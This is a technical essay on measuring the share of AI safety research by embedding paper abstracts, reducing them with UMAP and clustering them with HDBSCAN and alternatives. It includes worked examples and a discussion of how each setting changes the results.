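The two reward-model papers have a similarity of 25 ÷ (5.39 × 5) = 0.93. The safety reward-model paper and the governance proposal are about the same danger, but their similarity is only 9 ÷ (5.39 × 5.10) = 0.33. The safety paper would be closer to the governance proposal than to the other reward-model paper only if its score for misaligned behaviour were above 7.5 instead of 2. Few technical abstracts contain that much text about motivation.

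The closest test of whether real embeddings separate papers by aim comes from invasion biology, the study of species introduced into new ecosystems. In *SemCSE-Multi*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) used 954 abstracts that people had labeled by which of ten hypotheses each paper addressed. The hypothesis is an imperfect proxy for a paper's purpose, but a closer one than the species or ecosystem it studies. They measured how well the similarity of two papers' embeddings predicted whether the papers shared a hypothesis, using a rank correlation on which 0 means no relationship. SPECTER scored 18.9 and SPECTER2 22.1.

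They also had a language model rate how similar pairs of papers were in particular respects. SPECTER's similarities had a correlation of 34.5 with the ratings for species, 31.5 for ecosystem, 26.1 for hypothesis and 24.0 for methodology, so it mostly grouped these papers by what they studied. But SemCSE, an earlier model of theirs that learned from machine-written summaries instead of citations, matched the ratings for hypothesis (35.0) better than those for species (29.3). A safety map may therefore depend on which embedding model its maker chose.

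### Embedding the purpose instead of the abstract

If abstracts contain too little information about purpose, the mapper could have a language model write a sentence on what each paper is for, then embed that sentence. Brinner and Zarrieß did something similar with 37,786 abstracts. They had a language model write separate summaries of each abstract's hypothesis and of other aspects, such as species and methodology. They trained an embedding model on each kind of summary, then trained a single model to produce all of these embeddings directly from an abstract.

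The hypothesis embedding scored 42.0 against the human labels, about twice as high as SPECTER or SPECTER2. That score is better than it looks, because even a perfect embedding can't score 100 when the labels record only whether two papers share a hypothesis. If one pair in ten shared a hypothesis, the highest possible score would be about 52.

The method failed for the papers' recommendations, where the correlation was only 7.8. Brinner and Zarrieß think this is because abstracts rarely make explicit recommendations, and the language model sometimes wrote summaries that the abstracts didn't support. The same could easily happen with safety motives, since abstracts often don't say why the authors did the work. A language model that invents safety motives for ordinary papers would inflate the safety share. Brinner and Zarrieß told their model to answer "Not applicable" when an aspect was missing,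 a sensible precaution that evidently didn't prevent all unsupported summaries.

In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues at CSET (2024) also used summaries, but to classify papers rather than embed them. They had a language model write one sentence on each paper's motivation, problem and methods, then classify the paper from that sentence. For papers on developing large language models, precision was 88% and recall was 100%. This suggests that a one-sentence summary can preserve a paper's subject, but they didn't test whether it preserves the paper's purpose.

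A cheaper option is an embedding model that accepts instructions. EmbeddingGemma 2 has a standard prefix for clustering, and *ULME* (2026) uses the instruction "Represent this arXiv title and abstract for topic clustering" for the arXiv task. Someone mapping the research could replace "for topic clustering" with something like "according to the harm it is meant to prevent". This might not work, because a model trained to group papers by topic may largely ignore the change, and no instruction can recover a motive that the abstract leaves out.

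Full text would more often include the motive, usually in the introduction, but many papers aren't freely available in full, and older models can't process texts that long. Schechter Vera and colleagues trained EmbeddingGemma 2 on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, enough for many short papers. However, averaging over a whole paper could leave the motive with little effect on the vector. The titles and abstracts in moiri-gamboni's project averaged 255 tokens, so a 30-token sentence about safety would be 12% of a typical input, but less than 0.4% of an 8,192-token text. Embedding the abstract together with the introduction might be a good compromise.

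Using less text can also make the vectors less useful. When Cohan and colleagues removed the abstracts and kept only the titles, SPECTER's average score dropped from 80.0 to 68.1, although its classification score fell only from 84.2 to 82.2. Adding authors' names to the title and abstract lowered the average to 67.3, even though names could help identify safety papers, since some researchers work mainly on safety.

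### Checks before clustering

The most useful check on the embeddings is to read the nearest neighbours of known safety papers. For example, a mapper could pick 30 safety papers from different areas, list the ten most similar papers to each, and read all 300 abstracts. If 120 of them are about safety in a corpus where the overall share is about 3%, the embeddings clearly contain information about safety. But the other 60% are not about safety, so whole clusters will probably also mix safety papers with other work. The mapper should break the results down by area, because good results for adversarial examples could hide bad ones for reward models or governance.

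Aiken and colleagues did a coarser version of this check on embeddings of whole academic fields. Business and economics had a high cosine similarity, as expected, while biology and political science had a low one. Embeddings that fail such a test are useless, but passing it is only weak evidence that they can distinguish topics within AI.

The spread of similarities is also worth checking, because some models put all their embeddings in a narrow cone, so that even unrelated papers have a high cosine similarity. To prevent this, Schechter Vera and colleagues trained EmbeddingGemma 2 with a penalty that grows with the squared similarity of random pairs. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative. Random pairs of AI papers should score higher because they share a field.

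A mapper can compare the similarity of a few thousand random pairs of papers with that of pairs known to be related. Averages of 0.30 for random pairs and 0.75 for related ones would be a comfortable gap, while 0.85 and 0.90 would be worryingly close. moiri-gamboni abandoned ModernBERT because its similarities covered a much smaller range, and suspected that its makers hadn't optimised it for clustering. Embeddings with a narrow range can still place the right papers nearest to each other, so it's best to read some neighbouring papers before rejecting a model.

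## Reducing the dimensions with UMAP

A program that looks for dense regions may find hardly any among vectors of 768 numbers, even when the embedding puts related papers next to each other. Density is the number of papers per unit of volume, and volume grows very fast with the number of dimensions. Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a circle by 4, the volume of a ball in 10 dimensions by 1,024, and the volume of a ball in 768 dimensions by a number with 232 digits. No corpus has enough papers to fill such a space, so almost every small region is empty.

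Distances between points also become nearly equal in high dimensions. Random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine similarity close to 0, so two random vectors of length 1 are usually between 1.39 and 1.44 apart. Distances between real texts vary more than that, but they still tend to be similar, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) found in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* when they embedded 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia in 768 dimensions.

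The usual remedy is to shorten the vectors first, which is called dimensionality reduction. A popular method is UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). *Using UMAP for Clustering*, a guide for umap-learn, the software package that implements UMAP, shows how much difference the method can make on 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The images were clustered with HDBSCAN, a program that finds dense regions and leaves the remaining points ungrouped. HDBSCAN put only 17% of the images in clusters after an older method had reduced each image to 50 numbers, compared with 99% after UMAP.

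The extra clustering reduced accuracy a little. The score for the clustered images fell from 0.998 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match with the true digits. Digits are also an easy case, because there are only ten of them and they are distinct, while research topics overlap much more.

### PCA and t-SNE

The older method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on, and keeps the first few. Each paper's new numbers are its positions along those directions. PCA is fast and easy to interpret, but two directions are rarely enough for text. In the Wikipedia test, they accounted for less than 7% of the variance, and the picture was blurry.

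t-SNE, a method from 2008, tries to keep each point's nearest neighbours close and mostly ignores the larger distances. UMAP does the same with a stronger pull between neighbours, which makes its clusters more compact. Both separated the Wikipedia paragraphs into recognisable topics. UMAP's picture had clearer large groups, such as the countries of the world, while t-SNE's brought out small ones, such as individual countries.

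UMAP is more practical than t-SNE for clustering because it takes only slightly longer when the output has more than two or three dimensions, whereas the usual t-SNE programs become very slow.

### How UMAP works

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive the method from topology, but the calculation itself amounts to building a network of papers and then drawing it. The program first finds each paper's k nearest neighbours, using a fast approximate search. It then gives the link to each neighbour a weight:

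weight = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) ÷ σ)

Here d is the distance to that neighbour and ρ is the distance to the closest neighbour. The program sets σ separately for each paper so that the paper's weights add up to log₂ k.

Suppose k is 3 and a paper's neighbours are at distances of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30. Then ρ is 0.10, and the weights have to add up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58. The program tries different values of σ until it finds one that gives this total, about 0.075 here.

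| Neighbour | d | d − ρ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

If all three distances doubled, ρ and σ would double too and the weights would stay the same. A paper in a sparse field therefore has links as strong as those of a paper in a crowded one. This removes most of the information about how dense each field originally was. Clustering can still work because, as umap-learn's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, UMAP pulls together connected groups, which a program like HDBSCAN can easily pick out.

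UMAP gives each paper's closest neighbour a weight of 1, however far away it is. So a single governance paper in a corpus of technical papers has a full-strength link to some technical paper, and may end up in the middle of a cluster it has little to do with.

Links can be one-sided, since a paper on a niche subject may have a famous paper among its nearest neighbours without being among the famous paper's own. UMAP combines the two weights, p and q, into one:

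combined weight = p + q − pq

If p is 0.51 and q is 0.20, the combined weight is 0.61. If q is 0, the combined weight is 0.51, so a link that exists in only one direction is still kept.

The program then makes a rough first layout of the network in the chosen number of dimensions and improves it step by step. It measures how similar two papers are in the layout by:

s = 1 ÷ (1 + a·d^(2b))

In this formula, d is the distance between two papers in the layout, and the constants a and b control how quickly similarity falls with distance. If a and b are both 1, papers 0.5 apart have a similarity of 0.8, and papers 3 apart have a similarity of 0.1.

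The aim is a layout whose similarities match the weights in the network. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy, which adds up the following for every pair of papers, where w is the pair's combined weight:

w ln(w ÷ s) + (1 − w) ln((1 − w) ÷ (1 − s))

For a pair with a weight of 1, this simplifies to −ln s, which is 0.22 if the papers are 0.5 apart and 2.30 if they are 3 apart, so reducing the error pulls them together. For a pair with no link, it simplifies to −ln(1 − s), which is 1.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.11 at a distance of 3, so reducing the error pushes them apart. But moving an unlinked pair from 3 apart to 10 apart lowers the error by less than 0.1, so the formula hardly affects how far apart two groups end up once they are well separated.

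Calculating this for every pair would take too long. The 112,313 papers in moiri-gamboni's map form about 6.3 billion pairs, but with 15 neighbours each they would have at most 1.7 million links. UMAP therefore picks links at random, favouring those with high weights, and pulls each linked pair together. After each pull, it pushes one of the two papers away from a few others chosen at random, assuming they aren't linked to it, which is nearly always true. This step is called negative sampling, and it uses five random papers per pull by default, according to umap-learn's *UMAP API Guide*.

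### The settings

The n_neighbors setting in the software controls the number of neighbours, k, and defaults to 15. Low values bring out small topics but can also turn random variation into clusters. McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP on points scattered evenly through a cube, which have no clusters, and low values still produced apparent structure. They compare this to people seeing constellations in the stars. For clustering, umap-learn doubles the setting to 30.

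A higher number of neighbours can make safety research harder to find, because some of its topics are tiny. With 30 neighbours, each of the 26 policy and governance papers in the conference count would need links to papers on other subjects, even if the embedding had put all 26 side by side. It would be sensible to try several values and check whether the small safety topics remain distinct.

The min_dist setting controls how tightly UMAP can pack papers in the layout, and the program uses it to set a and b. A value of 0 suits clustering because it produces dense groups with clear gaps between them. Higher values spread the papers out and make a picture easier to read. McInnes and colleagues regard min_dist as essentially a matter of appearance.

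People usually choose between 5 and 50 output dimensions for clustering. The umap-learn documentation describes a typical sequence of PCA to 50 dimensions, UMAP to between 10 and 20, and then HDBSCAN, and moiri-gamboni uses 37 dimensions, which is also within the usual range. There isn't much theory behind these choices, though every safety share calculated from the clusters depends on the reduction. De Bodt and colleagues, who include McInnes, call the results of clustering in 5 to 10 dimensions promising but want more work to validate the approach.

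The random seed is the number that determines UMAP's random choices. With the same seed, software and data, UMAP should give the same layout again, while a different seed gives a somewhat different one. Fixing the seed therefore makes a map reproducible but no more accurate. It also slows the program, because umap-learn uses only one processor core when the user sets a seed.

Researchers can run the whole process with, say, ten random seeds and report the range of safety shares. If the share varies between 2% and 4%, quoting it to one decimal place is pointless. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that the clusters are real. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) shows that clusters change from run to run on some datasets, while on others the layout is extremely stable even though it is fitting noise. One of its remedies is to alter the data slightly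 before each run. Another useful test would be to shuffle each column of the embeddings among the papers, which destroys the topics, and run UMAP again. Any clusters in the new layout must come from the method.

### Clusters and the picture

A published map often involves two separate reductions, one to perhaps 10 dimensions for finding the clusters and another to two dimensions for drawing the map. The clusters determine only the colours of the dots on the map, so a cluster can look scattered there even if its papers are close together in the 10 dimensions.

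A flat picture can't accurately show all the relationships between topics. On a page, at most three topics can be equally far from one another, as the corners of a triangle. In 10 dimensions, up to 11 can. UMAP can also split a group that is continuous in the original data, an error called a "false tear" in the umap-learn documentation.

UMAP may also misplace papers that belong between two topics. De Bodt and colleagues mapped the genomes of 3,450 people and warn that someone with parents from different continents may appear inside one group instead of between the two. Similarly, a paper on interpreting reward models could end up among either the interpretability papers or the reward-model papers, and readers couldn't tell from its position that it was connected to the other group.

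Some mappers avoid scattered colours by clustering the points by their positions on the two-dimensional map. The clusters look tidy only because they are based on those positions, including any points the map misplaces. De Bodt and colleagues coloured their Wikipedia map this way to label what readers could see, and said that nobody should use those clusters for further analysis.

### The dispute over distortion

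Sharp criticism of these pictures comes from biology, where researchers use them to show which cells have similar gene activity. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the picture with its 30 nearest in the original data. They measured the difference on a scale from 0 (the same cells) to 1 (no cells in common), and the averages were consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the two lists share about 14 of their 30 cells.

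They also found that changing n_neighbors could make a group of cells appear under one experimental condition and not another, or make the group vanish. To show how little the shapes mean, they wrote a program that arranges cells in the outline of an elephant. By their measures of the distances between cell types and the spread within them, the elephant was roughly as faithful to the data as UMAP or t-SNE. They concluded that such pictures do more harm than good, even for exploring data.

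Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the elephant comparison and got the same results, but argued that it had tested the wrong thing, because UMAP and t-SNE aren't designed to preserve distances. Lause and colleagues instead used a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the picture to predict its type. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time with UMAP and t-SNE, and less than 62% of the time with the elephant or PCA.

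The original studies had mostly found their cell types by clustering, which could have favoured methods that produce clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore also simulated data with known types. UMAP and t-SNE again separated the types, while the elephant and PCA did not.

UMAP and t-SNE kept only between 15% and 40% of a cell's exact nearest neighbours, compared with under 5% for the elephant and PCA. So the dots around a cell are usually cells of the same type, but most of them are not the cells closest to it in the original data.

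Lause and colleagues make the stronger argument about the elephant, since a plot that groups similar cells together is more useful than one that doesn't. But their result may not apply to safety research. Cell types differ in thousands of measurements, while a safety paper on reward models may differ from other papers on reward models in only a sentence or two.

Both sides also accept that two-dimensional pictures distort distances, and neither recommends using them for quantitative analysis. This is their most important point of agreement for measuring a share. De Bodt and colleagues, including Kobak and McInnes, give the same advice, although they have more reason than most to defend the methods.

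*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret the distances between clusters in plots that don't preserve those distances, and often use PCA to identify clusters although it is poorly suited to that. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) argues mathematically that t-SNE can overstate clusters, and also cites earlier experiments in which t-SNE failed to show real clusters.

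### Reading a two-dimensional map

A map of AI research can reveal unexpected problems in the data that a mapper would want to find before counting anything. De Bodt and colleagues report that such maps have revealed groups of retracted papers, wrong labels and duplicate records. A separate group of papers with a common subject is also a reasonable hint that the subject is a real topic, provided that the mapper then checks it in the original embeddings.

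Papers plotted near each other are probably on similar subjects, but the papers nearest to a given paper may not be the most similar to it. Finding the most similar papers from the embeddings is more reliable and takes seconds.

The distance between two islands means very little. Alignment and reinforcement learning could land at opposite edges of the map even if they have a lot in common, and another random seed might put them side by side. The directions mean nothing either, since rotating the whole map wouldn't change how well it fits. De Bodt and colleagues suggest leaving the numbers off the axes so that readers aren't tempted to measure anything.

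An island's area does not measure a field's share of research. Larger fields tend to have larger islands, partly because UMAP evens out density. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists the failure to capture variation in density as a known fault of both UMAP and t-SNE. But the space each paper takes up also depends on the settings. Suppose 300 of 10,000 papers are about safety, and the layout gives each of them twice as much room as other papers. The safety island would then cover 5.8% of the occupied area, although the safety share is 3%.

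## Finding clusters by density with HDBSCAN

After UMAP has reduced each paper to a short list of numbers, another program groups the papers. A common choice is HDBSCAN, which comes from *Density-Based Clustering Based on Hierarchical Density Estimates* (2013), by Campello, Moulavi and Sander. It finds dense groups of papers and labels the rest as noise, which doesn't imply that anything is wrong with them.

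HDBSCAN extends an older method, DBSCAN, which looks for clusters at a single density chosen by the user. No single density suits a map of AI research. A density low enough to pick out a thinly spread subject such as governance might merge all of computer vision into one cluster, and one high enough to separate the topics within computer vision might leave every governance paper as noise. UMAP evens out much of this variation in density, but not all of it. HDBSCAN goes through all the densities and keeps the groups that persist over the widest range. The user doesn't have to choose a density or the number of clusters.

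### The steps, on seven points

Suppose a corpus has seven papers, and the reduction has left each with a single number: 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30. The numbers clearly form two groups of three, with 30 on its own. HDBSCAN finds these groups and the outlier in five steps, which the documentation for the Python package hdbscan explains in detail.

It first measures how crowded each point's surroundings are, using the core distance, which is the distance to the point's kth nearest neighbour. If k is 2, the core distances are:

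| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core distance | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 19 |

The program then replaces the ordinary distance d between two points, a and b, with their mutual reachability distance:

mutual reachability distance = max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b))

Points 0 and 1 are 1 apart, but the core distance of 0 is 2, so their new distance is 2. The distance between 12 and 30 rises from 18 to 19. This change moves isolated points further away from everything else. Without it, a few stray papers between two topics could cause the program to merge the topics.

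The second step is to find the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total length. The links here have lengths 2, 2, 8, 2, 2 and 19, from left to right. A tree has one link fewer than it has points, so the tree for moiri-gamboni's map has only 112,312 links.

Removing the links one at a time, longest first, produces a hierarchy. Removing the link of length 19 isolates the point 30. Removing the link of length 8 then splits the other six points into two groups of three, and removing the links of length 2 breaks up both groups.

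In a real corpus, most of these splits just detach one or two papers from a large group. The fourth step therefore condenses the hierarchy using a minimum cluster size. If a split produces a piece smaller than the minimum, its points drop out of the cluster, and the cluster continues without them. A split counts as real only if both pieces reach the minimum. With a minimum of 3, the point 30 drops out of the full set, and the split into two groups of three counts as real.

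Finally, the program chooses which clusters to keep. It converts each distance into a density level, λ = 1 ÷ distance, and gives each cluster a stability score:

stability = sum over the cluster's points of (λ when the point leaves − λ when the cluster begins)

| Cluster | λ at the start | λ when points leave | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven points | 0 | 1/19 for the point 30, 1/8 for the other six | 0.05 + 0.75 = 0.80 |
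| 0, 1, 2 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3 × 0.375 = 1.125 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3 × 0.375 = 1.125 |

The default rule for choosing clusters, called excess of mass, works upwards from the smallest clusters. It keeps a larger cluster only if its stability is greater than the total stability of the clusters inside it. The two groups have a total stability of 2.25, more than the larger cluster's 0.80, so the program keeps both and labels the point 30 as noise.

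The alternative, leaf selection, is to take the clusters that don't split any further, whatever their stability. For the seven points, this gives the same answer. Suppose, though, that a cluster on interpretability has a stability of 5 and splits into two narrower topics with stabilities of 2 and 2.5. Excess of mass keeps the broad cluster, and leaf selection keeps the two narrow ones. According to hdbscan's guide to choosing settings, excess of mass tends to produce one or two very large clusters and some small ones, so moiri-gamboni, who wanted narrow research areas, used leaf selection.

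### How one setting can remove a topic

Now suppose the user raises the minimum cluster size from 3 to 4 and leaves the core distances unchanged. Removing the link of 8 still separates the two groups, but each has only three points, so all six points fall out at once. The only cluster left is the full set. By default, hdbscan doesn't allow the full set as an answer, because excess of mass can be biased towards it, so all seven points become noise. Turning on the allow_single_cluster option would at best put the two groups in the same cluster.

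None of the points has moved, and the two groups are as distinct as before. A small, young field can disappear from a map in the same way. The minimum cluster size in moiri-gamboni's map was 96 papers, and the smallest of the 153 clusters has about 96, so topics with fewer papers could not form their own cluster. Of the 20 clusters that the language model rated most relevant to safety, ten have fewer than 250 papers, including one of 205 papers on jailbreaking language models and one of 152 on attacks against reinforcement-learning systems. With a minimum of 250, none of these ten could have existed at its present size, and their papers would have been placed in broader clusters or labelled as noise.

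An automatic search tried values from 20 to 100 and picked 96. Because 96 was so close to the top of the range, moiri-gamboni suggested that a wider range might have given a better clustering. A higher minimum might have improved the score the search was using, but it would also have hidden more of the small safety topics.

A mapper who wants to measure safety research should therefore set the minimum cluster size according to the smallest topic that matters. The 26 policy and governance papers in the conference count, for example, can form their own cluster only if the minimum is 26 or lower. But a very low minimum may produce thousands of clusters for someone to label.

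### Choosing min_samples

The k in the core distance is a separate setting, min_samples. A higher value makes the program stricter about what counts as dense, so it labels more papers as noise.

If the user doesn't set min_samples, hdbscan makes it equal to the minimum cluster size, so raising that size also raises min_samples. In the guide's example, which uses images of handwritten digits, a minimum cluster size of 60 produced only two clusters and left most of the images labelled as noise, even though several clusters found at lower settings probably had more than 60 members. Returning min_samples to 15 while keeping the minimum cluster size at 60 restored most of the earlier clusters, except some of the smaller ones. With min_samples at 1, the program put most of the images in clusters. Anyone who raises the minimum cluster size just to get fewer, larger topics should therefore set min_samples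 separately first.

The meaning of min_samples also depends on the software. In *sklearn.cluster.HDBSCAN*, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the count includes the point itself. With a value of 3, a point's core distance is therefore its distance to the second-nearest other point, as in the example. In the hdbscan package, it is the distance to the third-nearest. For the point 2, the third-nearest is 10 and the second-nearest is 0, so its core distance rises from 2 to 8. The core distances of the six grouped points are then all between 8 and 10. This makes the links within each group longer than the link of 8 between the groups, so the groups no longer stand out.

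As a result, a user who sets the minimum cluster size to 3 and keeps the other defaults should get two clusters from scikit-learn and seven noise points from hdbscan. The difference hardly matters when min_samples is 20 or more, but a published map should still state the software, version and settings.

### Why half of a corpus can be noise

HDBSCAN labelled 49.57% of the papers in moiri-gamboni's map as noise. The developer suggested that these papers might belong to emerging research areas or span several fields, but thought it more likely that the settings needed adjusting.

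The settings probably explain part of the noise. With min_samples at 21, a paper needs 21 close neighbours before its surroundings count as dense. Leaf selection also adds to the noise. When a broad cluster loses papers before splitting, those papers don't belong to either of the narrower clusters, so leaf selection treats them as noise. Excess of mass may keep the broad cluster, including those papers. On the same tree, leaf selection therefore leaves at least as much noise as excess of mass.

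But some noise would remain with any reasonable settings. A topic with 60 papers can't form a cluster when the minimum is 96, however close together the papers are. A paper that combines two subjects may lie between their clusters, and a survey of a whole field may not be close to anything. If new topics produce much of the noise, safety papers may be overrepresented in it, which would affect any safety share calculated from the clusters. Reading a random sample of 200 noise papers would show whether safety papers are overrepresented.

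The program also scores how strongly each paper belongs to its cluster, from 0 to 1. The average in moiri-gamboni's map was 0.43, which the developer took to mean moderate confidence. However, noise papers score 0, and the standard deviation of 0.45 suggests that the average includes them. If so, the half of the papers that were placed in clusters average about 0.85, which indicates high confidence.

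### Reassigning noise

The simplest way to reduce noise is to lower min_samples. *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization* (2025) describes testing several values on social media posts and choosing 1 to get few outliers and a "reasonable" number of topics. Choosing a value because the results look reasonable may be fine for exploring a subject, but it is a weak basis for estimating the percentage of AI research that is safety work.

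A mapper can also keep the clusters as they are and move each noise paper to the nearest one. The hdbscan package can calculate how strongly a paper belongs to each cluster, and the mapper can pick the strongest match. Another method is to find the paper's ten nearest neighbours that have a cluster and choose the most common cluster among them. It's probably better to find these neighbours in the original embeddings, since UMAP may have misplaced the paper.

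Both methods assign every paper to a cluster, even papers that don't belong in one. In the seven-point example, the point 30 would join 10, 11 and 12, although it is 18 away from the nearest of them and they are only 1 or 2 away from each other. A cut-off helps. For example, the mapper could reassign a paper only if it is at least as close to the cluster as the furthest tenth of the cluster's members, and leave the rest as noise.

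Running HDBSCAN again on the noise alone, with a lower minimum cluster size, may turn up small topics that the first run missed. This seems the most promising method for safety research, because it creates new clusters instead of adding doubtful papers to existing clusters. The mapper should report the clusters from the second run separately, because they met a lower size requirement.

### The validity index DBCV

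Mappers often use a score to choose among the many possible settings. In *Density-Based Clustering Validation*, Moulavi, Jaskowiak and colleagues (2014) proposed DBCV, a score for density-based clustering, because earlier scores assume that clusters are round and cannot handle noise.

For each cluster, DBCV compares two distances. The sparseness is the longest link inside the cluster's own spanning tree, leaving out the links to its outermost points, so it measures the thinnest part of the cluster. The separation is the shortest distance from the cluster to any other, again ignoring the outermost points. Both use a form of mutual reachability distance. The cluster's validity is:

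validity = (separation − sparseness) ÷ the larger of the two

A cluster with a sparseness of 2 and a separation of 8 has a validity of (8 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.75, and swapping the two figures gives −0.75. The score for the whole map is the average of the clusters' validities, weighted by each cluster's share of all the papers, including noise. It is always between −1 and 1.

Noise papers add nothing to the average but still count in the total, so more noise lowers the score. Piekenbrock and Hahsler point this out in *dbcv*, the manual for their own version of the score. If every cluster has a validity of 0.75 and half of the papers are noise, the score is 0.375.

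The search in moiri-gamboni's project chose the settings that scored highest, at 0.294, on a fast approximation of DBCV. Because 49.57% of the points were noise, even perfect clusters would have scored only 0.504, so the clusters themselves had an average validity of about 0.58. McInnes, Astels and Healy warn in *Source code for hdbscan.hdbscan_* that the approximation may not be an objective measure of quality and is only for comparing settings. The developer knew this and tried to calculate the full score, but technical problems prevented it.

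Even a high score on the full DBCV wouldn't show that the clusters match research fields, because DBCV uses only the positions of the points. It measures how dense and separate the clusters are, and a cluster can be both without being a useful category. The 240 papers on electrocardiograms in the same map might score very well, but we couldn't tell from the score whether they are safety research.

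Using DBCV after UMAP is also somewhat circular, because UMAP opens gaps between groups and DBCV gives higher scores to clusters separated by gaps. If UMAP has exaggerated the clusters, the score will be too high. The search also compared scores across different layouts of the same papers, with 15 to 100 output dimensions and 30 to 100 neighbours, so it could have selected a layout because its distortions raised the score.

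DBCV is still useful for ruling out bad settings. To choose among the good ones, someone mapping the research could hand-label a few hundred papers and see which settings keep the known safety papers together. Moulavi and colleagues note that such labels usually don't exist in advance, which is why scores like theirs are popular.

### k-means and neighbour graphs

The best-known alternative is k-means. The user chooses the number of clusters, and the program places that many centres at random. It assigns each paper to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its papers, and repeats until nothing changes. This aims to minimise the sum of the squared distances between papers and their centres.

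McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, object to k-means because the user has to know the number of clusters, every paper has to go in one, and the method assumes that clusters are round. They distinguish clustering, which looks for natural groups, from partitioning, which divides up all the data whether or not it has any groups. They argue that a method for exploring data should make it obvious when there are no clusters to find, and that k-means doesn't. Their paper presents a faster version of HDBSCAN, an alternative to k-means, but their objections are fair.

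With two clusters, the smallest total of squared distances for the seven points is 154. K-means reaches this total when the centres start at 0 and 30, putting 0 to 12 in one cluster and the outlier, 30, alone in the other. If the centres start at 0 and 10, k-means stops with 0, 1 and 2 in one cluster and the other four points in the second. The total is then 274.75, but moving any single point to the other centre would increase it. With three clusters, k-means can find both groups and the outlier.

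Community detection, a method from network science, is another option. The mapper links each paper to its nearest neighbours, much as UMAP does, and then looks for groups with many more links inside them than between them, often using the Leiden algorithm. This method does not require reducing the data to a few dimensions, so it avoids the distortions of UMAP's layout. Like k-means, it normally puts every paper in a group.

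| Method | Result for 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30 |
|---|---|
| HDBSCAN, k = 2, minimum size 3 | {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12}, with 30 as noise |
| HDBSCAN, k = 2, minimum size 4 | No clusters |
| k-means, two clusters, best result | {0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12} and {30} |
| Community detection, two neighbours each | {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12, 30} |

HDBSCAN doesn't always do so well on real abstracts. *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents* (Arcan, 2026) compared it with k-means and with Gaussian mixture models, which are similar to k-means but allow stretched clusters. The test used 5,000 arXiv abstracts, four embedding models (including SPECTER and SciBERT) and five random seeds. K-means and the mixture models generally matched arXiv's subject areas better, while HDBSCAN was more sensitive to noise and often found too few clusters.

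This is evidence against HDBSCAN, but it doesn't apply directly to safety maps. Arcan apparently ran all three methods on the full embeddings without first reducing their dimensions, which puts HDBSCAN at a disadvantage. The subject areas were also very broad, with all of computer science counting as one. Arcan chose the number of clusters for k-means, between 3 and 12, by picking the one that best matched the true subjects, and tuned HDBSCAN's settings in a similar way. Someone mapping topics without labels can't do this for either method.

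Arcan also cites an earlier study of arXiv papers in which the number of clusters strongly affected purity, the percentage of papers that belong to the main subject of their cluster. Purity was 69.4% with as many clusters as subjects and 99.9% with many more. Some of that increase is automatic, because a cluster with a single paper is always 100% pure.

Evidence on community detection comes mostly from networks. *Leveraging Non-linear Dimension Reduction and Random Walk Co-occurrence for Node Embedding* (2026) tested how well different methods recover known groups in real networks. Louvain, the predecessor of Leiden, did about as well as embedding the network, reducing the embedding with UMAP and clustering the result. The data were already networks, which favoured Louvain, so the result may not hold for graphs built from text embeddings.

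It may be best to measure the share of safety work with two of these methods. If safety research forms a distinct group under both HDBSCAN and community detection, that group is less likely to be an artefact of either method.

### How much clusters change between runs

The usual way to compare two clusterings is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts the pairs of papers that share a cluster:

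ARI = (shared − expected) ÷ (average − expected)

Here "shared" is the number of pairs together in both runs, "expected" is the number that would be together in both by chance, and "average" is the mean number of pairs together in each run. Suppose one run groups six papers as ABC and DEF, and another groups them as AB and CDEF. The first run puts 6 pairs together, the second puts 7 together, and 4 pairs are together in both. There are 15 possible pairs, so chance would give 6 × 7 ÷ 15 = 2.8 shared pairs. The ARI is (4 − 2.8) ÷ (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. Identical runs score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

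*TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard methods for finding topics in text often reach an ARI of only about 0.72 between runs, though the paper is introducing a graph-based tool to replace them. It attributes the differences between runs partly to HDBSCAN's sensitivity to its starting point, but HDBSCAN has no random starting point. When a map made with UMAP and HDBSCAN changes with the seed, the cause is almost certainly UMAP.

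Some settings give much more stable results than others. *Much of Geospatial Web Search Is Beyond Traditional GIS* (2026) grouped web search queries with UMAP and HDBSCAN, took the ten combinations of settings with the best DBCV scores, and ran each with six seeds. For six of the ten, the standard deviations of both the score and the fraction of noise were below 0.05. The other four varied more, though all ten had scored well on a single run. The chosen combination left an average of 38.9% of the queries as noise. The final map used a seed whose score was close to the median, which is a good practice because it avoids picking the most flattering result.

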